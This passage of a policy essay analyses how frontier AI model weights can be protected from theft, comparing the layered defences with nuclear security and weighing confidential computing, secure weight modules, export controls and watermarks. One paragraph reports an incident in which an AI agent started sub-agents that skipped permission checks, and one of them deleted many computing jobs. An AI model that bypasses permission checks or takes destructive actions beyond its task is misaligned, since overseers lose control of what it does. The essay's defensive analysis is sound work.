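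Multiplying the chances also has the same weakness here as in Mueller's twenty hurdles, because a capable group may do well at every stage. But Levi's argument depends less on the arithmetic than Mueller's does. It requires only that the later layers stop some of the plots that the earlier ones miss, not that the overall chance of success be one in a million.

### The same layers for weights

| Nuclear layer | Counterpart for weights |
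|---|---|
| Detection, delay and response at the site | Good: access controls, monitoring, limits on outgoing data |
| Accounting | Partial: records of who used or moved the files |
| Pursuit and recovery | None |
| Border detectors | None once the files have left the developer's network |
| Police and intelligence work | Weak: few preparations stand out |
| Forensics | Partial: a way to recognise a copy that comes to light |

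Defence in depth for model weights most closely matches that for nuclear material at the site where they are kept. Because the weight files are large, a limit on outgoing data slows a thief as a thick wall would. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, which a thief could copy in about 21 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, copying it would take about two weeks, giving the developer far more time to notice and cut the connection. Stopping a transfer partway is still worthwhile, because a thief with only half the files would probably have a model that worked badly or not at all.

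Accounting works less well for files. The developer can record every access to the weights and every large transfer, but an intruder may be able to switch off the recording or use a machine that it doesn't cover.

Two incidents at Anthropic show how much this matters, though neither involved stolen weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on a company document, describes an employee who gave an open-ended task to an AI agent on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, where nobody was recording what the agent did. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, a clue that would not have existed if the agent had copied something instead.

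In the other incident, in April 2026, contractors at outside firms obtained a digital key that let them use several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had been accessible to them for roughly two weeks. Such slow detection is tolerable when someone is using a model on the company's machines, because the company can still end their access. If someone were copying the weights, two unnoticed weeks could be long enough to take all of them, even over a slow connection.

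Recovering stolen nuclear material has no counterpart for model weights, because seizing one copy leaves any other copies in place. Border controls also fail, because a thief can send the files abroad over the internet.

Police and intelligence services would also have much less to look for. A bomb-maker needs metalworkers, explosives and a workshop, while a small group with stolen weights needs one server of a kind that thousands of businesses rent. Running a thousand agents would take hundreds of accelerators, which a cloud company might notice, but a state could use its own. Undercover work could still catch a criminal who tries to sell a copy, but it would not reveal who had already bought one.

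### What the lost layers were worth

To see how much protection disappears, imagine an object with three layers before the theft that each stop 90 percent of attempts, and two layers after it that each stop 70 percent. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all five is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00009

or 9 in 100,000. Without the last two layers, it is 100 in 100,000. Removing them multiplies the successes about elevenfold (1 ÷ 0.09), even though they were the weakest of the five.

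The owner could make up for the loss by strengthening the first three layers until each stopped about 95.5 percent of attempts, which would mean cutting each layer's failures by more than half. A single new layer that stopped 91 percent of attempts would have the same effect if it were independent of the others.

The difficult part is keeping the layers independent. Suppose one attacker in a hundred can get through all three early layers, perhaps because a senior administrator is working for them. If each layer still stops 90 percent of attempts on average, testing the layers separately would give the same results as before, but together they would let through at least ten times as many attackers as independent layers would.

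| Successes per 100,000 attempts | Layers independent | One attacker in 100 passes every early layer |
|---|---|---|
| With the two later layers | 9 | 97 |
| Without them | 100 | 1,074 |

The correlation weakens the defence almost exactly as much as losing both later layers, and the two effects multiply. Adding more early layers of the same kind barely helps. With eight independent layers instead of three, only one attempt in 100 million would succeed, but with the same administrator on the attacker's side, about one in a hundred still would.

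The protections on weights could realistically fail together, because many of them are software and the same people run them. One stolen password, one flaw in a widely used program or one disloyal employee might defeat several at once. The layers that remain after a theft of nuclear material are more varied. A thief who got plutonium by bribing a guard or stealing an administrator's password would still have to get it across a border and learn to machine it. A developer without such later layers therefore lacks the protections least likely to fail along with the rest.

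A chain of layers also protects only one route to the weights. If a developer keeps its main copy behind three layers and leaves a forgotten test copy behind one, a thief who finds the test copy has a 10 percent chance of stealing it, a hundred times the chance of stealing the main copy. RAND makes the same point about different kinds of attack. Better software security doesn't make up for an unlocked server room or an employee who takes bribes.

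Layers of nuclear security can push a thief from one danger into another, but blocking one route to an AI model's abilities may make a worse one, stealing the weights, more attractive. The commentary on Anthropic's report relays the company's concern that stricter customer checks and defences against distillation increase the incentive for theft by making those abilities harder to get by other means.

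### RAND's five security levels

RAND based its five levels on interviews with 32 experts and a review of known attacks. Each level from SL3 upwards includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Main additions | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | All copies on a few monitored systems; outside security tests | Not specified |
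| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Fewer people with access; joint approval of sensitive actions | 2 |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks; secrecy rules like those for top-secret material | 8 |

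Keeping fewer copies of the weights comes early because the other measures depend on it. A company can't watch every copy if it doesn't know where they all are. SL2 does not cover disloyal insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest dangers for a company at that level.

At SL3, most employees who work with the model can use it only through software that makes copying the weights difficult. This reduces the number of people a spy could usefully recruit and helps against hackers, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. SL3 also adds honeypots, decoys that look valuable and alert the security team when someone accesses them.

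From SL3 upwards, the company has to assume that an attacker may know of unpublished software flaws. At SL4 the opponents are state hackers who may know many of them, and RAND no longer trusts software alone for the most important protections. A hardware limit on outgoing data still works after an intruder takes over the machine, unlike one that exists only in software. The company also vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. Another SL4 measure is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip is using it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, though it was not ready for production use in 2024.

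SL5 conflicts with selling the model. Under SL5, the stored weights sit on a network with no outside connection, and even people allowed into the room can't take large amounts of data out of it. But a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet. RAND suggests a new kind of device that would hold the weights and let through only a narrow range of requests and answers. Nobody had built one when RAND wrote its report, which is one reason RAND called SL5 "currently not possible".

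The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

They also argued about limits on outgoing data, and rough arithmetic helps explain why. An accelerator that produces 2,000 tokens of text per second sends out only about 8 kilobytes per second, so a developer that serves customers from one accelerator could set a very low limit without affecting anyone. But 10,000 accelerators would send out about 80 megabytes per second, and a thief who disguised stolen data as 1 percent of that traffic could remove a model the size of K3 in a little over three weeks. The limit still helps, especially if it applies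 separately to each accelerator, but it becomes less effective as more people use the model.

These defences protect files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the methods that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. These methods are harder to guard because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Limits on outgoing data can't stop an engineer from explaining an idea in conversation. An employee might also be able to describe a secret architecture to someone who has stolen the weights but can't run them. The large size of the weights is one of their owner's few advantages, and it doesn't protect the knowledge needed to use them.

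### Where developers and laws stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on assessments of security at OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), relaying the same story in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts them below SL3. Anthropic disputes how the newspaper characterised the assessments and says RAND made them without access to the company's internal systems.

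Outside assessors could easily miss protections that a company doesn't disclose, so the exact level is uncertain. But Anthropic's own account leads to a similar conclusion about states. Anthropic says in its August 2026 report that its protections should hold against criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies. It does not claim this for sophisticated insiders or for state attackers who combine several unpublished flaws, and says that no leading developer can currently stop them.

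The company lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, a ban on running unapproved programs, physical security keys, and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts. Several of these closely match RAND's recommendations. The public version omits caveats about six of the ten and doesn't identify which six. This is understandable because the caveats could help an attacker, but outsiders can't tell how many of the controls are as strong as they sound.

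Companies are also paying more attention to spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. In a filing before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic said that people had been applying for its jobs under false identities and would probably continue to. These measures concern the layers most likely to fail together, because an insider can get past several at once.

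Attackers, meanwhile, have better tools. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported in September that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. Breaking into a company doesn't mean an attacker can steal terabytes of weights, but a developer that plans for today's criminal hackers may soon face criminals with abilities that RAND in 2024 expected mainly from states.

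Anthropic has become more cautious about what it promises. An unofficial online guide to its safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that the company considers its higher security standards "potentially impossible" to meet alone. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the industry should do, and replaces some firm commitments with public goals, on which Anthropic will grade its progress. One goal is to start ambitious research projects on information security. Setting goals may be more honest than making promises the company can't keep, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to account.

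The law does little to fill the gap. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a minimum standard. Its incident-reporting rule covers a theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so a developer could discover a theft and have no duty under that rule to tell the state until someone was hurt. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice under that law agree to report a theft of weights within five days, which would provide a much more useful warning than California's rule.

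Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that governments should require them to. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls on governments to require developers, and the firms that run models for others, to secure the systems they control.

### The dispute over SL5

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, calls it implausible that companies could secure their models against superpowers. It concludes that developers should focus on keeping weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, and that the major powers should restrain each other through deterrence. A state that tried to dominate others through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

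People who want protection against states draw the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that even SL3 is "well below what you need" against a country like China. She wants the industry to strengthen its defences urgently. RAND argued in 2024 that companies needed to start investing at once because the missing technology takes years to develop. It also said that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

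The two sides agree that no company could stop a superpower from stealing its model weights today. They disagree about whether to treat that as a fixed condition or as a reason to start building better defences. Part of the disagreement comes from treating security as something that either works or fails. According to RAND, the leading state hackers can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that would require SL5. A developer that moved from SL3 to SL4 would still be vulnerable, but a state would have to make the theft one of its few top priorities.

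Delay is also more valuable for weights than for uranium, because a stolen model loses most of its value within a year or so. If better security delayed a theft by six months, the thief might get a model that anyone could soon download. Even if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a superpower would eventually succeed, it could still be worth spending a great deal to delay the theft.

The narrower goal of keeping weights from rogue actors depends partly on keeping them from states, or on those states guarding their stolen copies well. If a superpower steals a model, terrorists or criminals can steal it from either the developer or the superpower, whichever has worse security.

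On the other hand, the measures that distinguish SL5 are expensive and would slow down researchers, so it makes little sense to impose them on every model. A released model serves millions of people over the internet, and stealing it would give a rival state a lead of a few months at most. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research is more valuable to a rival state and easier to isolate, since only the developer's own staff need it. Such a model seems the best place to begin with SL5, although the staff would lose some of the speed that makes it valuable.

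### After a theft comes to light

If a developer learns that somebody copied its best model three weeks ago, it can find and close the route the thief used. This protects the next model but not the stolen one. The other useful steps all aim to make the stolen copy less harmful or to find out who has it.

The developer should warn governments first, because others can act only if they know about the theft. It can tell them what the model does well, which of its safeguards a thief could remove, and how much computing power it needs to run. A company may hesitate because the news would embarrass it and might frighten customers or investors, but any delay gives the thief more time while nobody is preparing.

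An episode in December 2026 that did not involve theft shows what an early warning can look like. On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. Eight large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the two AI developers brought forward their own switch, which had been several years away, and restricted access to the research. They noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". The warning identified what defenders needed to replace without revealing how to break it. A developer whose model had been stolen would need to do the same with much less time.

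The developer's greatest remaining advantage is that it still has the model. It can search browsers and operating systems for the same flaws the thief could find, usually with far more accelerators. It can report what it finds to the software's maintainers and lend the model to those who defend hospitals, banks and power companies. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI may favour defenders. A theft would shorten that period, and the developer would have to do this work in the time left.

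This works best for software that updates quickly, such as browsers, and worst for the equipment in power stations. The thief also needs only one flaw that the defenders haven't fixed. For biology, the developer has less to offer, because a vaccine or a stock of protective equipment takes much longer to produce than a software update.

Finding the culprit can take a long time. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory, accused six Chinese companies of distillation going back to at least late 2024. Intelligence agencies may have known much earlier than they said so. But if public attribution of a weight theft took nearly two years, the stolen model would be obsolete by then, so the accusation might discourage later thefts but would do little about that one.

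A stolen copy is easier to recognise if it appears in public. The developer could test a suspicious service with a secret phrase of the kind Banerjee proposes, or compare its answers with the original model's. If the developer obtained the files, it could compare the weights directly, since ordinary fine-tuning would leave most of them close to their old values. A cloud company that learned it was hosting the stolen model could shut it down, but the thief could move the files to another provider and, if Hyperstack's experience with K3 is a guide, have the model running again in about an hour.

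## Can stolen weights be made harder to use?

Encryption tied to particular chips could make stolen weights nearly useless, much as a coded lock does for a stolen nuclear warhead. Developers can already buy a weaker version of this protection, but one that might stop a leading state is still years away. Most other proposals leave the stolen weights usable and try to keep the thief from getting computers to run them, identify the copy later, or threaten whoever runs it.

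### Locks on nuclear warheads

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded device inside a nuclear weapon that blocks detonation until someone enters the right code. The United States developed PALs because it kept many weapons in Europe, where allied forces would use some of them in a war. American inspectors found allied aircraft ready for take-off with working American bombs on board, a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and a lone 18-year-old American sentry on guard. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy responded by ordering locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it.

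The earliest locks had three-digit mechanical combinations. Later ones take up to 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. The designers thought it was harder to stop a thief from bypassing the lock than from guessing the combination. In 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory set out to make a weapon that would disable itself if anyone tampered with it, rather than an indestructible lock. Once disabled, the weapon has to go back to the factory before it can work again.

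Analysts wrote in the 1980s that even a thief with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory probably could not set off one of the newer weapons without the code. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, is more cautious, describing measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. A disabled warhead still contains its fissile material, so its thief is no worse off than someone who stole the material alone.

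The armed forces resisted PALs for years. They eventually accepted them, partly because locked weapons could be spread more widely in a crisis without a loss of control. Even so, when two NATO members fought in 1974, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller American weapons in Europe still had no PAL. The secret code at missile silos in the United States was reportedly eight zeros for a time.

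### Why a file cannot lock itself

A PAL works because the weapon contains both the lock and the machinery that the lock controls, but a file of weights contains no machinery. The thief runs the model on their own computer, so they can delete any password check the developer adds to the software. A limit on wrong guesses also fails, because the thief can start again from a fresh copy.

Encryption works better because it scrambles the weights with a secret key. If the key is long enough, nobody can guess it, so a thief who copies the scrambled file without the key can't use it. But an ordinary accelerator needs the unscrambled weights to run the model, so the operator has to decrypt them at some point. An intruder who reaches the machine then can take the weights or the key in usable form.

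The developer therefore needs a place to hold the unscrambled weights where nobody can see them, not even the person who administers the machine.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing tries to protect model weights inside ordinary commercial chips. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the computer cannot read.

The developer stores the weights encrypted. When a protected accelerator starts up, it signs a statement of what it is and what software it is running, using a private key built into the chip. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the software with an approved list, a process called attestation. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection, and the chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area. Someone who copies the disk gets only encrypted data,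 and so does a cloud company's employee who reads the machine's memory from outside.

Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, and list this as the fourth-highest priority in AI security. They report that large chip makers and cloud companies already sell the basic technology. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for serving models to customers.

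The same paper describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Different manufacturers' chips have no common format for attestation. Engineers also lack tools for monitoring a system they cannot look inside, or for investigating a break-in to one. Most of the effort so far has gone into inference, although the unfinished versions of a model that a developer saves during training are also valuable and can represent months of computing.

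Developers have a commercial reason to keep trying, similar to the one that persuaded the American military. A company that can lock its weights to attested chips can run its model on a customer's own servers without handing the model over.

While the model runs, though, the protected area holds the weights in usable form, so their security depends on the boundary around that area. According to Gekker and colleagues, even the most advanced systems rely on dozens of components, and a failure in any one of them can expose the weights. Attestation shows that the chip is running the approved program but not that the program is free of flaws, so a program with a bug that lets data out would still pass the check. The people who approve the software or run the key server could also release the weights without attacking a chip.

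The chip's private key matters just as much. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider chips that would report their own location to foreign inspectors. They see protecting the key as the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could forge the reports. Forged attestations would be a similar danger. Scher and Thiergart add that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

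Confidential computing should therefore stop most dishonest data centre employees and most criminals who break into a storage system. It may only delay a state that can study the chips in its own laboratory.

### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues propose a stricter device, the secure weight module (SWM), to defend against the most capable attackers. It would store the weights and do all the calculation inside one sealed unit, which would make the weights hardware-bound in the full sense.

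The module would have no operating system and could not run general-purpose programs. It would take requests and return answers, and its circuits would have no command for reading the weights. Its memory would be split into a store that accepts the weights once and a working area for inputs, intermediate results and outputs. Fixed pathways between the two would keep weight data out of the working area. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations, and sensors would trigger the erasure of sensitive data if someone tried to open the case.

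This last feature is much like a self-disabling warhead, except that a false alarm does the owner less harm. The module erases only one copy of files the developer still has, while a disabled warhead is out of use until the factory repairs it. Designers can therefore make the module's sensors very sensitive and accept some false alarms.

A thief also gains more by extracting the weights from one module than by defeating the lock on one warhead, which yields only one bomb. The extracted weights are a file that runs on any suitable machine, so the modules that nobody broke into no longer protect anything. The modules therefore have to meet a higher standard than a PAL.

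Nobody has built an SWM. The closest existing devices are hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that hold cryptographic keys and use them on request without revealing them. Their circuits are fairly simple, whereas an SWM would need something like an entire GPU inside its case. A single GPU would still not hold the largest models. Kimi K3 fills most of the memory of eight current accelerators, so an SWM for a model that size would have to enclose a whole server, or several modules would have to exchange data over protected links.

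Gekker and colleagues set out a good deal of unfinished research:

- Current standards for tamper resistance were not written with states in mind. Leading firms estimate that protection at that level needs 18 months to four years of development.
- Somebody has to generate, hold and replace the cryptographic keys. In today's confidential computing this falls to the chip maker by default, and developers or governments may want a different arrangement.
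- Updating the module's internal software changes what attestation reports, so a careless update could break the check or leave a gap in it.
- The module should slow the model down by less than about 10 percent.

The paper estimates that a complete module is several years from production. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. The paper discloses that some of its recommendations, such as testing and auditing, could bring the company business. The disclosure does not cover the module.

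A model's answers carry information about the model, a problem less like anything in the nuclear case than the others. A designer can limit how much information they carry. Suppose the model chooses each token from a table of 160,000. If the module returns only the chosen token, it reveals at most about 17 bits, because 2 to the power of 17 is roughly 131,000. If it returns the probability of every token at 16 bits each, it reveals up to 2.56 million bits. Gekker and colleagues suggest restricting outputs this way, hiding the model's written reasoning, adding a little random noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions.

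But even plain answers are enough for distillation, so a working SWM would still leave thieves a slower, more expensive route. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem for many uses of AI.

An SWM would also do little to protect a model still in training, because it is mainly for inference and weights can be written to its store only once. This matters because a rival state may most want a model that hasn't been released. SWMs also protect only the copies inside them, so if a researcher keeps an ordinary copy for experiments, a thief can take that one, just as someone in 1974 could have taken a warhead without a PAL.

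### Limits on computing power

A thief who gets usable weights then needs accelerators. Governments can restrict who may buy or rent them, and the United States has done this more than any other country.

The newest American rule took effect on November 19, 2026 and extends the controls from selling chips to renting them out. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres already providing such computing have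 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials saw a risk that buyers there would pass them on. Some American companies are exempt from this last requirement.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and run as one.

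To see how large that is, take Nvidia's H200. In a separate rule in January, BIS (2026) moved to case-by-case review of exports to China for chips below 21,000 TPP, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* names the H200 as one of them. The threshold therefore corresponds to more than 570 H200s:

12,000,000 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 571

One copy of Kimi K3 runs on 16 H200s, less than 3 percent of the limit, so a customer could rent enough for 35 copies and still be under it.

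The rule is aimed at large AI companies, so it barely affects a thief who needs only a few copies, and it doesn't cover a criminal group based outside the listed countries at all. It matters much more to a state that wants a large AI workforce, because that workforce would need hundreds or thousands of times the limit.

Even there, the effect is partly on price. A rack of B300s was selling on the black market for $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). An intelligence service could easily afford one rack, but a thousand would cost $2.8 billion, if smugglers could supply that many.

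The November rule also dropped the one American export control written specifically for weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created the control for certain advanced closed models in the last days of the Biden administration. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Dropping the control changes little for thieves, since they do not apply for export licences. The control would have mattered more for companies that send weights abroad lawfully.

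Identity checks by cloud providers could hinder smaller thieves. Under the January rule, BIS requires buyers in China and Macau to screen the people who use their chips remotely, and licence applicants must list remote users from eight places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. If every cloud provider in the world checked its customers this carefully, a known criminal would find it harder to rent a server. But a group using a plausible company would look like thousands of other customers, and a group that bought its own machines would not face a cloud provider's checks.

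A cloud provider could look for stolen weights by inspecting what its customers run, unless they use confidential computing, which hides their work from the provider. The same technology that keeps a cloud employee from copying an honest developer's weights would also keep that employee from recognising stolen ones.

### Accelerators that refuse to load a model

Another idea is to build the check into the accelerator. Before loading a model, the chip or its driver software would look for a certificate, much as a web browser does to check that a site is genuine. An approved authority would have examined the model and signed a fingerprint of its weights, which is a short number calculated from the whole file. The accelerator would recalculate the fingerprint and run the model only if it matched the signed one.

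A plain certificate would not be enough to protect against theft, because the developer's own files would need a valid one to run, and an exact copy would include it. The certificate would have to name the machines that may use it, which makes the scheme similar to hardware-bound weights. It would still add some protection, because a bare, decrypted copy of the weights would not run on any accelerator that enforced the certificate rule.

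The check would be easiest to add to the driver, the software that controls the accelerator. A manufacturer could include it in an update, but a machine's owner can decline the update or try to modify the driver. A check built into the chip would be harder to remove, but it would require a new generation of chips.

Scher and Thiergart describe something in between, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A secure processor sits beside the accelerator and can record what is in the accelerator's memory or control which other chips it connects to. An enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They had in mind treaties under which governments declare their data centres and let inspectors in, but the owner of a hidden server has no reason to fit the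 device.

Many proposals of this kind also target large training runs, which a thief of finished weights can skip. One that Scher and Thiergart find promising limits how much data can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could not then take part efficiently in a larger training run, but it could still run a model to answer questions, which is what most thieves would want it for.

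The biggest practical objection to chip locks is that the chips already sold don't have them. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 in 2026 on accelerators that Nvidia had introduced in 2022. If every new accelerator had a lock from tomorrow, unlocked ones would probably remain good enough for a small group for at least four more years, and their resale value would rise. A state that makes its own chips could leave the lock out.

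The objection from lawful users may be harder to answer. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so every company, student or hobbyist who fine-tunes a model would need a new certificate. Exempting weak models would help, but the chip would then have to estimate a model's capability before running it, and file size is a poor guide. It is also unclear what the authority would certify, since nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is safe.

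Whoever held the signing key could decide which models anyone may run, and a government might use that power against foreign competitors or political opponents. A missing certificate could also delay urgent, legitimate work. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the company needed an open-weight model immediately to analyse the attack. PALs did not raise these problems, because the government that wanted the locks owned all the weapons.

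### Watermarks

A watermark in the weights lets the owner recognise a copy and, if each copy carries a different mark, work out which one leaked, but it does not stop anyone from running the weights.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a watermark that records when and where a copy was made, for example in which data centre. They turned this into a 128-bit message with an error-correcting code, which adds spare digits so that a reader can repair mistakes, and spread it over randomly chosen weights in one layer. Each weight moves by a tiny amount:

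change = 6 × σ ÷ √R

Here σ is the typical spread of the weights in the layer and R is the number of weights chosen. If R is a million, each chosen weight would move by 0.6 percent of σ. That is too small to notice in any single weight, but someone who knows which weights were chosen can combine the evidence from all of them to detect the mark. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one accelerator.

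The team then fine-tuned the model, as a thief might. Fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong afterward, and the error correction recovered the whole message.

But the fine-tuning used only 1.2 million tokens. The attackers in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments used about 300 million, 250 times as many, to restore missing knowledge. Brown and colleagues also did not test what happens when someone tries to remove the mark, which a careful thief would do before publishing anything. They marked only one layer and assumed others would behave similarly. A developer could presumably mark many layers.

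A developer needs the files to read the watermark, so it doesn't help against a thief who keeps them private. Watermarks may be most useful for tracing leaks from the developer's own systems. A developer that finds its model on a file-sharing site could learn within minutes which data centre it came from and when, and close that route before the next model passes through it. Nuclear forensics also traces material to its source, but a model's owner has the advantage of adding the identifying mark in advance.

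### Threats of sabotage

The last proposal would leave the thief with working weights and machines but make using them dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage between rival powers, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It would start with covert cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres if those failed. Applied to theft, it would mean warning other governments that data centres running a stolen model are targets.

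The argument has some force where the other measures are weak. A rival superpower may be able to break a hardware lock, and it makes or buys its own accelerators and doesn't care about certificates. But it needs huge data centres to get the most from a stolen model, and those are expensive, slow to replace and hard to hide. An attack could destroy the machines, which are scarcer than the weights, although copies of the weights would still exist elsewhere.

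To carry out the threat, the victim would have to know about the theft and then find the buildings running the stolen model. From outside, a data centre running a stolen model looks like any other, and a government that stole it could say it had trained the model itself. A thief with spare machines elsewhere could also move the work quickly.

A mistaken strike on a large data centre could do great harm, because the centre may also serve banks and hospitals, and the country that owns it may have nuclear weapons. Even a strike that hits its target could make the machines harder to monitor. After the air strikes on Iran in 2025, inspectors lost track of the uranium, and a state whose data centres were attacked might likewise scatter its machines and stop telling outsiders what it was running.

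Gekker and colleagues rank a national deterrence strategy as the top priority, but its aim is to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. A government that threatened to sabotage other countries' data centres would find it harder to insist that nobody interfere with its own. It could instead threaten to respond to theft with sanctions, criminal charges or expulsions, which are more credible because they are less frightening.

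### Three kinds of thief

The table covers the case where a thief has copied the stored files but doesn't have the developer's keys. Only the first two measures would keep those files from working, and a developer can adopt them without the rest of the world's cooperation. The table omits training-data filtering because it works differently, by keeping a dangerous subject out of the model no matter which machine runs it.

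| Measure | Readiness in late 2026 | Criminal group | State with few chips | Rival with many chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | On sale, not yet in general use | Probably stops it | Delays it, perhaps for long | May only delay it |
| Secure weight module | Several years away | Should stop it | Probably stops it | Might stop it |
| Export controls on chips | In force | Hardly affect it | Limit how many copies it runs | Raise its costs |
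| Identity checks by cloud providers | Patchy | Hinder a careless group | Hinder large rentals | Little effect |
| Accelerators that check certificates | Mostly an idea | Hinder it once older chips wear out | Same, unless it finds unlocked chips | No effect if it makes its own |
| Watermarks | Tested on one layer | Trace a copy that surfaces | Little effect if it keeps the copy private | Little effect if it keeps the copy private |
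| Threats of sabotage | Untried against stolen models | No effect | Might deter large-scale use | Might deter it, at the risk of war |
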